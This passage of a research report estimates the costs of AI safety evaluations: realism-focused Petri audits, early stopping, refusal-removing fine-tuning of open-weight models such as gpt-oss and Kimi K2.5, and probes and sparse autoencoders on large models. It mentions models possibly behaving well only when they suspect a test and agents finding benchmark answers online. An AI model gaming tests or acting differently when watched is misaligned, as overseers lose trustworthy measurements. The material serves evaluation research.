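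The problem set is also going out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. No model that Epoch had tested by then could have learned those solutions in training, but later models might. Epoch would then have to compare models on the remaining problems.

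### An audit of behaviour in simulated conversations

Some examiners want to know how a model behaves when it is not aware of being tested. They often use Petri, a tool in which a second model, the auditor, invents a situation, plays the people in it and supplies the results of any tools the tested model uses. A third model then scores the transcript for worrying behaviour, so the examiner pays for the use of all three models.

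*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses extra compute to make such conversations harder to recognise as tests. At each turn, the auditor drafted four possible actions and revised each twice, using criticism from a copy of the tested model. The copy then chose the most realistic draft. The main experiment compared this method with ordinary Petri and a simpler realism filter, using 149 scenarios and four models.

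To measure realism, researchers showed a model one test transcript and one from real use and asked which looked more real. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the test transcript was judged more real 26% of the time with the new method and 10% without it. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 1% to 6%. Most of the tests therefore remained recognisable despite the extra spending.

The main experiment had up to 1,788 conversations (149 × 4 × 3). The team used a random 50 of the 149 scenarios in later experiments to limit costs.

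The extra computing could have gone into longer audits instead. To use as much computing as the new method, Ahlqvist and colleagues raised the auditor's limit in ordinary Petri from 30 turns to 235, spread over several branches of the conversation. The worst branch contained more worrying behaviour than the realistic audits but was easier to recognise as a test. At present, longer audits are therefore the better choice for anyone trying to find as much misbehaviour as possible. Realism would matter more if models began to behave well only when they suspected a test.

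### Benchmarks that train models

Some benchmarks include training a model, so the examiner has to rent chips as well as buy tokens. Hugging Face estimated the cost of several such benchmarks, assuming $2.50 an hour for an H100 and $1.50 for an A10, an older and smaller chip. HELM, a question-answering benchmark from 2022, is included for comparison.

| Benchmark | One evaluation | Trains models | Cost |
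|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | One model on 42 sets of questions | No | $85–$10,926 |
| RE-Bench | 7 research engineering tasks of up to 8 hours | Yes | $140–$840 |
| ResearchGym | 5 research tasks, three attempts each | Yes | $540–$1,260 |
| The Well | One network design on 16 physics and biology datasets | Yes | about $2,400 |
| MLE-Bench | 75 data science competitions, 24 hours each | Yes | about $5,500 |
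| PaperBench | Replication of 20 machine learning papers | Yes | about $9,500 |

The range for RE-Bench covers only the chips. The Well tests network designs for scientific simulation, not language models, but it shows how the costs add up. A researcher trains a new design for 12 hours at each of five settings on each of 16 datasets, which takes 960 GPU-hours. At October 2026 prices for an H100, that works out to about $2,600 to $3,400.

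Apart from ResearchGym, these prices cover one model and one pass. Comparing six models on PaperBench with three passes each would cost about $171,000 (arithmetic). OpenAI, which created PaperBench, also offers a version that grades the code without running it. This reduces the total to about $4,200, but an agent can get credit for code that would not have reproduced the paper's results.

### Why long tasks leave less to cut

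Question sets are repetitive. Two models usually agree on most questions, so their ranking depends on the few where they differ. According to Hugging Face, researchers who re-examined HELM could cut its computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another group reduced MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

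Agent benchmarks offer smaller savings. They have fewer tasks (CORE-Bench Hard has 45), each task requires a long run, and the result of a run depends partly on luck. The best method that Hugging Face found keeps only the tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time, since tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to distinguish between agents. This method cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. At that rate, HAL with eight repeats would cost between $91,000 and $160,000 instead of $320,000.

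When the test itself trains a model, no general method lowers the cost, so the cost-reduction factor is about 1. The examiner needs the trained model to get a score, and cutting the training short changes what the test measures.

These factors all come from studies of ranking, whereas a safety examiner usually wants to know whether a model can do something dangerous. Removing the tasks that earlier models almost always failed would remove the ones most likely to reveal a new ability. The filter for agent tasks would have discarded the whole Erdős set on the day of its release.

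### Stopping early

AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps every task eligible and saves on repeats instead. As AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains, the tool continually updates the range in which a model's true performance probably lies. It does this for individual tasks and for groups of tasks, and it stops sampling under either of two rules:

- The range has become narrow enough to meet a target the examiner set in advance.
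- The range has stopped changing, so further runs would add little.

If neither condition applies, testing continues to the planned end. The first rule saves money because halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. For a model that succeeds half the time, the margin is about plus or minus 20 percentage points with 25 runs, 10 points with 100 and 5 points with 400 (arithmetic).

Early stopping is riskiest when success is rare. A model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts has a 78% chance of failing 50 times in a row, and after 50 failures the estimated range for its success rate already looks narrow. Optstop therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. That threshold is rather low for some safety work, since Irregular counted a cyber task with a 1.7% success rate as practically solved.

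In AISI's trials, optstop saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores. The trials used public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, whose short questions cost little to repeat many times. A campaign with only three planned attempts per task, like MirrorCode, has far fewer repeats to drop, and AISI warns that leaner designs may save less. The percentages are shares of runs, not of money. On an agent benchmark, the share of money saved would be smaller than the share of runs if optstop mostly cancelled short, successful runs.

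Examiners can check the tool on their own tests at no risk, either by applying it to results they already have or by having it report during a full evaluation what it would have saved. Tasks have to run in random order, because otherwise the early results may come mostly from easy tasks.

### Sharing run logs

Different groups often pay for the same evaluation. Hugging Face describes a developer, a university group, an auditing firm and a journalist running overlapping models on overlapping benchmarks, then publishing little more than a score. The article argues that using each costly evaluation twice would save more money than all the compression methods together. That is plausible for agent and training benchmarks, where compression achieves little, but not for question sets. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers, has created a common format for results, along with tools that convert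 existing logs into it.

Logs can help explain a benchmark score. For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues published all their logs and used a language model to search 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. In eight cases, an agent had found the correct answers online instead of solving the task. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file, so the score partly reflected faults in the test setup. Other groups can now study these problems without paying to repeat the runs.

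Old logs can't show how a new model would behave or what a larger budget would have achieved. If they are published, agents with internet access may also find the answers in them, and later models may learn those answers in training. Epoch keeps three of the MirrorCode programs private for this reason, but releases the other 22 and its harness.

### Two price trends

Whether campaigns become cheaper depends on which model the examiner wants to test. Applied for one year to an evaluation that costs $10,000 today, the two trends that Gundlach and colleagues measured on benchmarks of science questions, mathematics and software would give the following (arithmetic):

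| What the examiner pays for | Yearly change | Cost after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Any model that matches today's score | Falls by a factor of 5 to 10 | $1,000–$2,000 |
| The best model available at the time | Rises by a factor of 3 to 18 | $30,000–$180,000 |

Both trends can hold at once. In an example from the paper, if computation becomes 10 times cheaper but the next small improvement needs 100 times as much of it, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

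In the short talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier estimated that thorough and timely testing would cost "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". Testing would cost less if an examiner waited for prices to fall, but the warning would then come after many more people could afford to use the ability being tested, including anyone who meant to misuse it.

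How long that warning lasts is less certain. Cottier cited estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Gundlach and colleagues arrived at lower rates, partly because they counted all the tokens a model used to complete a benchmark, and newer models use more of them. Their samples of record-setting models include only five to seven models per benchmark. On the software benchmark, the closest of the three to agent work, the estimated fall is based on 13 prices, and its margin of error includes no fall at all.

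## Fine-tuning open-weight models to test their worst-case risks

The benchmarks in the previous section measure a model as its developer released it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on such models, points out that nobody can recall the weights after release. A refusal on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show what the model could do after someone else fine-tunes it.

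OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, show that refusals can hide a model's capabilities. On a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer. A copy that OpenAI had trained further scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that testing an open-weight release should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify it.

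### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger gpt-oss model, with about 120 billion parameters, as dangerous as possible. The company mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. One version was trained only to stop refusing requests. A second was also trained to solve biology problems using a web browser. A third was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text.

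The team compared the altered models with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss did no better than o3, it was probably below that level too. The comparison with the open-weight models showed how much releasing gpt-oss would add to what people could already download.

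In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but did worse on OpenAI's other benchmarks. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models. On four more tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had built training data for that skill.

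Fine-tuning hardly changed the hacking results. On professional-level challenges, the gain was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of five simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals could not help because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. Other ways of improving performance added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

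OpenAI's safety group concluded that the altered models did not reach High capability, and OpenAI released gpt-oss. Only gpt-oss received the extra training, so the comparison understated what the other open-weight models could do and made the release look riskier. But the extra training may have fallen short of what an attacker could achieve, so the study sets a lower bound on the worst case. The datasets were small, the harness was simple, and the team did not try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

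Wallace and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in comparing a release with existing open models. Each new model may be only slightly more capable than the last, but a series of such releases could cross the High threshold. The hacking result is also specific to a model from 2025, and newer open-weight models have done much better on similar tasks.

The study assumed an attacker with a budget of "7 figures USD in GPU hours" who could not train such a model from scratch. At October 2026 rental prices for H100s, $1 million would buy about 283,000 to 365,000 GPU-hours. The main text gives no figure for the computing the study itself used. An outside group with the same budget would still lack OpenAI's internal training software and some of its datasets.

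### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked METR and other outside reviewers to comment on the method before it finished the study. According to METR (2025), the reviewers first received a draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and test transcripts. These first results came from o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had altered in the same way as the model it planned to release. The reviewers then met the researchers to ask questions.

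OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight. The review led OpenAI to correct a biology benchmark, an earlier version of which had overestimated performance, and to retest all the models.

METR could not check the thresholds behind the final decision. OpenAI said that it had registered internal thresholds for High biological capability in advance, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. METR reviewed the work under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between the draft and the final paper, though METR says its conclusions did not change. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and its remit did not cover better-funded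 actors, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model extensively and published the result.

The arrangement let outsiders improve the test with little compute, but not confirm the result independently. That would have required the weights and time to run their own training.

### Safeguards that survive further training

If further training can remove a model's refusals so easily, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. They then attacked the models by training them further on that kind of material.

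Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such an attack. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, with no loss of unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. Another safeguard helped against that, but no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

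This gap matters for gpt-oss because OpenAI gave its altered biology model a web browser. OpenAI had also cut some biology data in gpt-oss's training by about half, and found no clear effect when comparing the model with o4-mini. The two findings are compatible, since halving a subject's share of the training data leaves much more to learn from than filtering out nearly everything on it.

Filtering may not work as well on a frontier model. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, and O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until they reached 50% on a four-choice biology test, where guessing scores 25%. The questions covered harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A much larger model might work out some of the missing material from general biology.

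Attacking these models cost far less than building them. Training one on its full 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations, or 15,800 GPU-hours, which would cost $43,000 to $56,000 at October 2026 GPU rental prices. An attack of 300 million tokens takes about 9 GPU-hours and costs about $24 to $30. These estimates assume that each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. An outside group testing an existing model pays only for the attack, but it would have to train new models to find out whether a different training method would have made the model safer.

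The filtering also shows that operation counts can understate the computing time a job needs. It added less than 1% to the operations used in training, but it occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half. That works out to 2,880 GPU-hours, about 18% of the estimated GPU-hours for training one model. Much of the filtering was keyword matching on ordinary processors, which takes time but adds nothing to the GPU operation count.

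### Tests of very large models in 2026

In July 2026, the UK and US institutes jointly tested a much larger model, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. The institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) first appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

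Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the leading models did so for 20 on average. Its safeguards did not block any of these attempted attacks.

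The assessment reports no fine-tuning. Since Kimi K3 was already willing to attempt the attacks, removing refusals would probably have changed little, as with gpt-oss. But the results don't show how much more capable the model could become with further training on hacking tasks. AISI considers audits with full model access one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open weights. Moonshot has since released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports, so others with enough chips can now try such an audit.

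An independent group did fine-tune an earlier model in the series, Kimi K2.5. *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written summary, says one tester cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of compute and about ten hours of work, while keeping its main abilities. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* also puts the cost at a few hundred dollars. Both accounts are second-hand, but the amount is plausible because $500 would rent 16 H100s for about 9 to 11 hours at October 2026 rates (our calculation).

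Taken with the gpt-oss study, this suggests that an examiner's budget depends heavily on the question. Testing whether fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals can cost hundreds of dollars, but measuring how capable a determined attacker could make the model may cost thousands of times as much, if OpenAI's assumed seven-figure budget is realistic.

### The computation, and why the bill is larger

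Suppose an examiner repeats the 300-million-token attack on a model with 32 billion active parameters. The training formula gives:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations

At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, this takes about 144,000 seconds, or 40 GPU-hours, and costs about $110 to $140 at October 2026 rental prices (arithmetic). Several other expenses make the total much higher.

Memory is the first obstacle. Fine-tuning all the weights of a trillion-parameter model takes about 200 chips to provide enough memory, even if those chips would finish the job in 12 minutes. Kimi K3 would need about 560 chips, or 70 servers, not counting the memory needed to process the text. All these figures are calculated estimates.

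The examiner also has to try many settings, since one failed attempt is weak evidence of what a patient attacker could do. Trying 20 settings with three repeats each would take 2,400 GPU-hours and cost about $6,600 to $8,500 (own calculation).

Repeat runs are necessary because training can go wrong by chance. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics to see whether it could improve itself. Their results show how unreliable small training experiments can be, although the study was not about safety. One method raised accuracy by 4.0 points in one run and lowered it by 2.8 in another, with only the random seed changed. In one reinforcement learning experiment, the model fell into endless repetition in all three runs, after one, two and three updates. A safety examiner could mistake a failure like this for evidence that a model resists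 harmful training.

Reinforcement learning also needs large amounts of sampling, because the model has to produce complete attempts before training can reward them. Suppose the examiner uses 264 hacking tasks, as OpenAI did, with 16 attempts per task, 50,000 tokens per attempt and ten passes through the set. Apart from the number of tasks, these figures are invented. The model would write 2.1 billion tokens. Training on them would take about 280 GPU-hours, and writing them would take about 94 at the same efficiency, or 940 if the chips ran a tenth as efficiently when generating text (all figures calculated). In the slower case, one run would cost about $3,300 to $4,300, roughly 30 times as much as the simple calculation suggests.

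Finally, the examiner has to test every altered model again. Xu and colleagues published an unusually detailed bill, grouped here into broader categories:

| Work | Runs | Tokens generated (millions) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiments | 7 | 2,855 | $1,713 |
| Matched comparison of training methods | 6 | 692 | $415 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 443 | $266 |
| Repeats with different random seeds | 4 | 470 | $282 |
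| Repeated tests of untrained models | 7 | 589 | $340 |
| Building test sets and profiling models | 7 | 101 | $61 |
| Pilots and smaller checks | 13 | 156 | about $93 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 48 | 5,303 | $3,171 |

Sampling, most of it for testing, took far more compute than training. A typical experiment had about 270 training steps of eight examples each, or at most about 4.4 million tokens of training answers. Each of the three largest experiments generated about 814 million tokens, roughly 180 times as many (calculated from these figures). The team sampled each test problem 128 times at four stages of training to distinguish real changes from luck.

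Its check on refusals shows that small tests can be unreliable. A trial with ten prompts suggested that training had weakened the model's refusals by 10 points, but the effect disappeared with 50 prompts. One of three later repeats again found a significant drop, while the other two did not. All these checks together cost about $2, so a larger set of prompts would have been easily affordable.

The same work would cost about $12,700 for a model with 32 billion active parameters if the price rose in proportion to active parameters (arithmetic). A safety examination would probably cost more, because the answers in this work averaged only about 1,500 tokens, whereas hacking tasks can take millions. At AISI's average of $10 per run, testing ten altered models five times on each of the 71 cyber tasks in its earlier suite would cost $35,500 (arithmetic). Ten training runs of 40 GPU-hours each would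 cost $1,100 to $1,400 (arithmetic).

### Full training, LoRA and hosted services

Most outside groups will avoid full training. The usual alternative is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. For a matrix with d rows and k columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices whose product is the change to the original:

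weights trained = r × (d + k), instead of d × k

The rank, r, sets the size of the add-on. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA at rank 32 trains about 262,000 weights instead of 16.8 million, or 1.6% (our calculation).

LoRA saves much more memory than computation, because each token still has to pass through the whole model and the training signal has to pass back through it. LoRA mainly skips calculating updates for the frozen weights, which reduces the operations per active parameter from about 6 to a little over 4. At that ratio, the 40 GPU-hours in the example would fall to about 27.

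In a hosted service, the host runs the servers and charges for use. Xu and colleagues used one called Tinker, which trains LoRA add-ons. For a model with a trillion parameters, the options compare roughly as follows:

| Method | Cost of computing | Engineering | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | At least 200 H100s, about $550–$710 an hour | Training across 25 or more linked servers | The widest range of changes, including large amounts of new knowledge |
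| LoRA on rented chips | At least 16 H100s, about $44–$56 an hour, with one byte per frozen weight | Splitting the model across two or more servers | Whether refusals come off and existing abilities emerge |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A metered price for training and sampling | Mostly preparing data and tests | Much the same as LoRA, if the host offers the model and permits the training |

A positive result from LoRA is as worrying as one from full training, since an attacker could use the same cheap method. A negative result is weaker evidence than one from full training, because the small set of weights that LoRA adds may not hold much new knowledge. Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to a short course of LoRA training.

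Hosted services are the easiest way to start, but the examiner gives up some control. The host chooses the models and training methods, can see the data and may forbid harmful training even for research. It also controls how the model runs during tests. When Xu and colleagues put the same 200 questions to an unchanged model twice, always taking its most likely answer, 8% of the results switched between right and wrong. They reduced this to 2% by sending the questions one at a time, but could not remove the rest from outside the service. An examiner who compares one answer per question before and after training would mistake some of this noise for an effect of the training.

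### What is possible on closed models

Outsiders had more opportunities to fine-tune closed models in early 2025, when *Illusory Safety* (2025) found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI has since closed its fine-tuning service to new users, so a similar test of its current flagship model needs the company's cooperation.

The developer can help without handing over the weights, either by providing a version that does not refuse, like the version of o3 that OpenAI used in its biology comparison, or by switching off the filters around the model. When UK AISI and CAISI compared US closed models with Kimi K3, they tested the US models with such safeguards disabled. Either arrangement lets an examiner measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide, for little more than the price of an ordinary sweep, but neither lets the examiner measure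 what further training could add.

To test a model's worst-case risks, the developer can fine-tune it in-house and let outsiders review the method, as OpenAI did with METR, or give outside examiners supervised access to its training system. With that access, examiners could choose the data, repeat failed runs and test the results themselves, but the developer would have to supply chips and engineers and trust outsiders with a deliberately dangerous version of its model.

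Fine-tuning tests are less urgent for closed models as long as the developer keeps the weights secure and restricts its own training service. Anyone who stole the weights could train them as freely as those of an open-weight model, and the developer could no longer monitor their use.

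## Studying the internals of very large models

Benchmarks and fine-tuning tests both evaluate a model by its output. Its activations can reveal information missing from the output, such as signs that the model is treating the conversation as a possible test.

The cheapest way to study a model's internals is to train a probe, a small classifier that recognises one thing the examiner has chosen in advance, such as lying. Examiners can avoid having to choose in advance by training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks one layer's activations into thousands of parts, some of which people can interpret. The most ambitious projects train networks like this for every layer of a model.

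DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from 2025, is a useful example for estimating the costs. It has 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of them active, according to *DeepSeek R1 0528*, a web page by the cloud company Vultr. It has 61 layers, and each layer passes on 7,168 numbers per token. Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters, so the figures below are on the low side for the largest open-weight models of 2026.

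### Storing activations or computing them again

At two bytes per number, the activations for one token take up:

61 layers × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes = 874,496 bytes, or about 0.87 MB

Storing the model's activations for a billion tokens would take about 870 TB, or 14 TB if the examiner kept only one layer (arithmetic). At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, the full set would cost about $17,500 a month to store (arithmetic).

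Most examiners can avoid this by computing activations as they need them. They run the model on some text, pass each batch of activations straight to the network they are training, and delete it. Running R1 on a billion tokens takes about 51 GPU-hours, calculated at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per GPU, and costs $140 to $180 at October 2026 rates for H100s. An examiner could do this about 100 times for the price of one month's storage. The weights still have to fit in memory, which takes two servers with eight H100s each if every weight is stored in one byte.

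Storing activations makes more sense when many networks have to train on the same activations at different times. It also makes shuffling easier. Shuffling helps because neighbouring tokens in a document produce similar activations, and training works better on a mixture from many documents. Without storage, the software has to keep a large buffer of activations and draw from it at random.

### Probes

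A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and converts the total into a probability:

probability = sigmoid(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A probe for one layer of R1 has 7,169 parameters.

Suppose an examiner has 3,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each and records the activations at the last token. The activations from one layer take up 43 MB and those from all 61 layers take up 2.6 GB, so a laptop can store them and train the probes. Processing the transcripts with R1 takes about nine minutes of one chip's time (these figures are all calculated). In practice, the examiner would pay about $50 to $110 to rent two servers for an hour or two, mostly to load the model.

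One researcher or a small team can build a probe. Goyal and colleagues' study of lie detectors, for example, had three authors. Most of the effort goes into collecting reliable examples, because someone has to produce lies and honest replies that differ in little else. The probe's output needs no interpretation, but the examiner has to check that the probe responds to lying in general and not just to the kind of lie in the examples. Goyal and colleagues' detectors generalized poorly to other kinds of lie. A probe also can't find problems that nobody thought to look for.

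### Sparse autoencoders on one layer

A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild activations from a small number of parts, called features. As McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe it, the network has two steps:

features = σ(W₁x + b₁)

rebuilt activations = W₂ × features + b₂

The function σ sets weak features to zero. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activations and the number of features in use. The network may have tens of thousands of features but use fewer than 150 for any one token. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable. One in Google's collection seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails.

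An autoencoder has about two weights for each pair of feature and activation. With 65,536 features on one layer of R1, it has 940 million parameters. Training it on a billion tokens takes about 4 GPU-hours, compared with 51 to run R1 on the same tokens. With a million features, it has 15 billion parameters and takes about 63 GPU-hours to train (all figures are calculated).

Real projects use more data. Each autoencoder in Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues' *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind's first large collection, was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Training the smaller R1 autoencoder on that many tokens would cost about $600 to $3,100, including the cost of running R1 (our calculation). The examiner would probably train several, since nobody knows the best number of features in advance.

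A student with one chip can do the same work on a small model. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained autoencoders on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, using 50 million tokens. The layer's activations for those tokens would take up about 230 GB (our calculation), which fits on an ordinary disk.

The features come without labels, so someone has to work out what each one means. McDougall and colleagues automated this by showing a language model passages that did and did not activate a feature, then asking it for an explanation. To test the explanation, they gave it to a model with a shuffled set of passages and checked whether the model could pick out the ones that activated the feature. If this takes 5,000 tokens per feature (an invented figure), labelling 65,536 features would cost about $650 at GPT-6.2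 Sol's input price.

The interpretability company Goodfire has trained two autoencoders on R1, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. They were the first public ones for a model of that size, according to Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025). The announcement gives no cost, but if the estimates above are roughly right, the chips were probably a smaller expense than the engineers. Goodfire calls R1 an engineering challenge to run at scale, and had to use its own software to do it. For researchers who can't run R1, the company published databases of the texts that activate each feature most strongly. File names in Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37* suggest that both autoencoders cover only layer 37 of R1's 61 layers.

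Goodfire's early experiments also show how easily an examiner could wrongly conclude that a feature has no influence on a model. The team tried to change R1's answers by strengthening particular features, a method called steering. This failed when they began at the start of the model's reasoning, and worked only after R1 had written a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". When they strengthened some features too much, R1 returned to its normal behaviour before becoming incoherent. Goodfire had not yet studied either effect systematically.

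Developers had already done similar work on closed models. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, but outsiders could not repeat the work because they did not have GPT-4's weights.

### Covering a whole model

A single layer shows only one stage of a computation that runs through the whole model. To follow a computation from start to finish, researchers need tools for every layer. Google DeepMind has disclosed more than most about what this takes:

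| Project | Models | Disclosed resources | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Gemma 2 | More than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3; about 20 PiB of stored activations | Eight, plus two advisers |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | About 110 PB of stored data; more than 1 trillion parameters trained | Six authors |

The 2024 project used about a fifth of the computation needed to train GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. By this report's arithmetic, a fifth of that is about 44,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $120,000 to $154,000 at October 2026 rates. The project probably took more GPU-hours than this, because the chips would sometimes have had to wait for data. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that the high cost of training a comprehensive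 set of sparse autoencoders limits research outside industry.

For the second project, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) gives the amount of data and the number of parameters. If each network learned from 4 to 16 billion tokens, as in the first project, training would take 17,000 to 67,000 GPU-hours and cost about $46,000 to $235,000 (arithmetic). These figures exclude running the Gemma models and any failed attempts. Storing 110 PB at the assumed $20 per terabyte would cost an outside group $2.2 million a month (arithmetic). Copying Google's approach would therefore be a poor choice for anyone without their own data centre.

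The collection contains autoencoders for three places in every layer. Each place has at least four, covering two sizes (about 16,000 and 262,000 features) and two levels of sparsity, according to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Doing the same for R1 would take 732 autoencoders with about 1.5 trillion parameters in total. Training them on 8 billion tokens each would take about 49,000 GPU-hours and cost $133,000 to $172,000, assuming 7,168 numbers at each place (own calculation).

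The examiner would also have to choose between storage and recomputing:

- Storing the activations would take 21 PB and cost about $420,000 a month.
- Running R1 again for each layer would take another 25,000 GPU-hours and cost $69,000 to $89,000 in total. The 12 autoencoders for one layer would just fit in memory beside the model on two servers (all arithmetic).

Interpreting the features could cost more than either. The 732 autoencoders would have about 102 million features, and labelling them all at the earlier rate would cost about $1 million (arithmetic). A sensible examiner would label only the features active in the transcripts under investigation.

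Even then, each autoencoder would describe its layer separately. To follow features from one layer to another, researchers use networks that learn from several layers at once, and the size of these networks grows with the square of the number of layers. In one type, the cross-layer transcoder, features found in one layer help rebuild the output of that layer and every later one. A 61-layer model would therefore need 1,891 pairings of layers (61 × 62 ÷ 2) instead of 61. McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation with specialised software, but still had to split the weights among many chips. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. For the larger ones, their multi-layer networks covered only four layers.

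Google DeepMind (2024) credits eight people and two advisers for the first collection, and McDougall did most of the work on the second. These teams look small for projects of this size, but the second project adapted training software that Google DeepMind already had. An outside group would first have to write or adapt its own software and learn to run a large model while recording its activations.

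However, a finished collection is free, so other researchers can build on it without paying for the training again, but they can study only the models the developer chose. The largest Gemma 3 model is about one twenty-fifth the size of R1.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Researchers who only need to record or change activations can share a computer that already has the model loaded. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) provides free access to such computers. Users write a short program on their own machine that specifies which activations to record or change, then send it to NDIF. The servers run the model with those instructions and return the results. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system lets many users share the same chips and the same copy of a model.

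The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for the project. The government had committed about $6.2 million of it, up from an initial $1.6 million, according to HigherGov, a site that tracks federal awards. Only people with a US affiliation or collaborator can use the publicly funded computers, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, but anyone can use the software on their own hardware.

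NDIF's hardware is modest. *Cracking open AI's black box*, a copy of NDIF's home page on another site, lists one server with eight H200 chips and six servers with four older A40 chips each. Renting eight H100s for a year at October rates works out to $192,000 to $247,000, and H200s cost more. Chips therefore probably account for a small part of the $9 million, which also has to support the software and a training programme for universities.

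The largest model on that page is DeepSeek R1, and NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024. R1 fits on the H200 server, which has about 1,130 GB of memory. Kimi K3 would not fit, because even at half a byte per weight it would need 1,400 GB by our calculation. NDIF can teach people to study large models and lets them test methods on R1, but an examiner who wants a model similar to those at the current frontier would need bigger servers.

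### What Anthropic does with its own models

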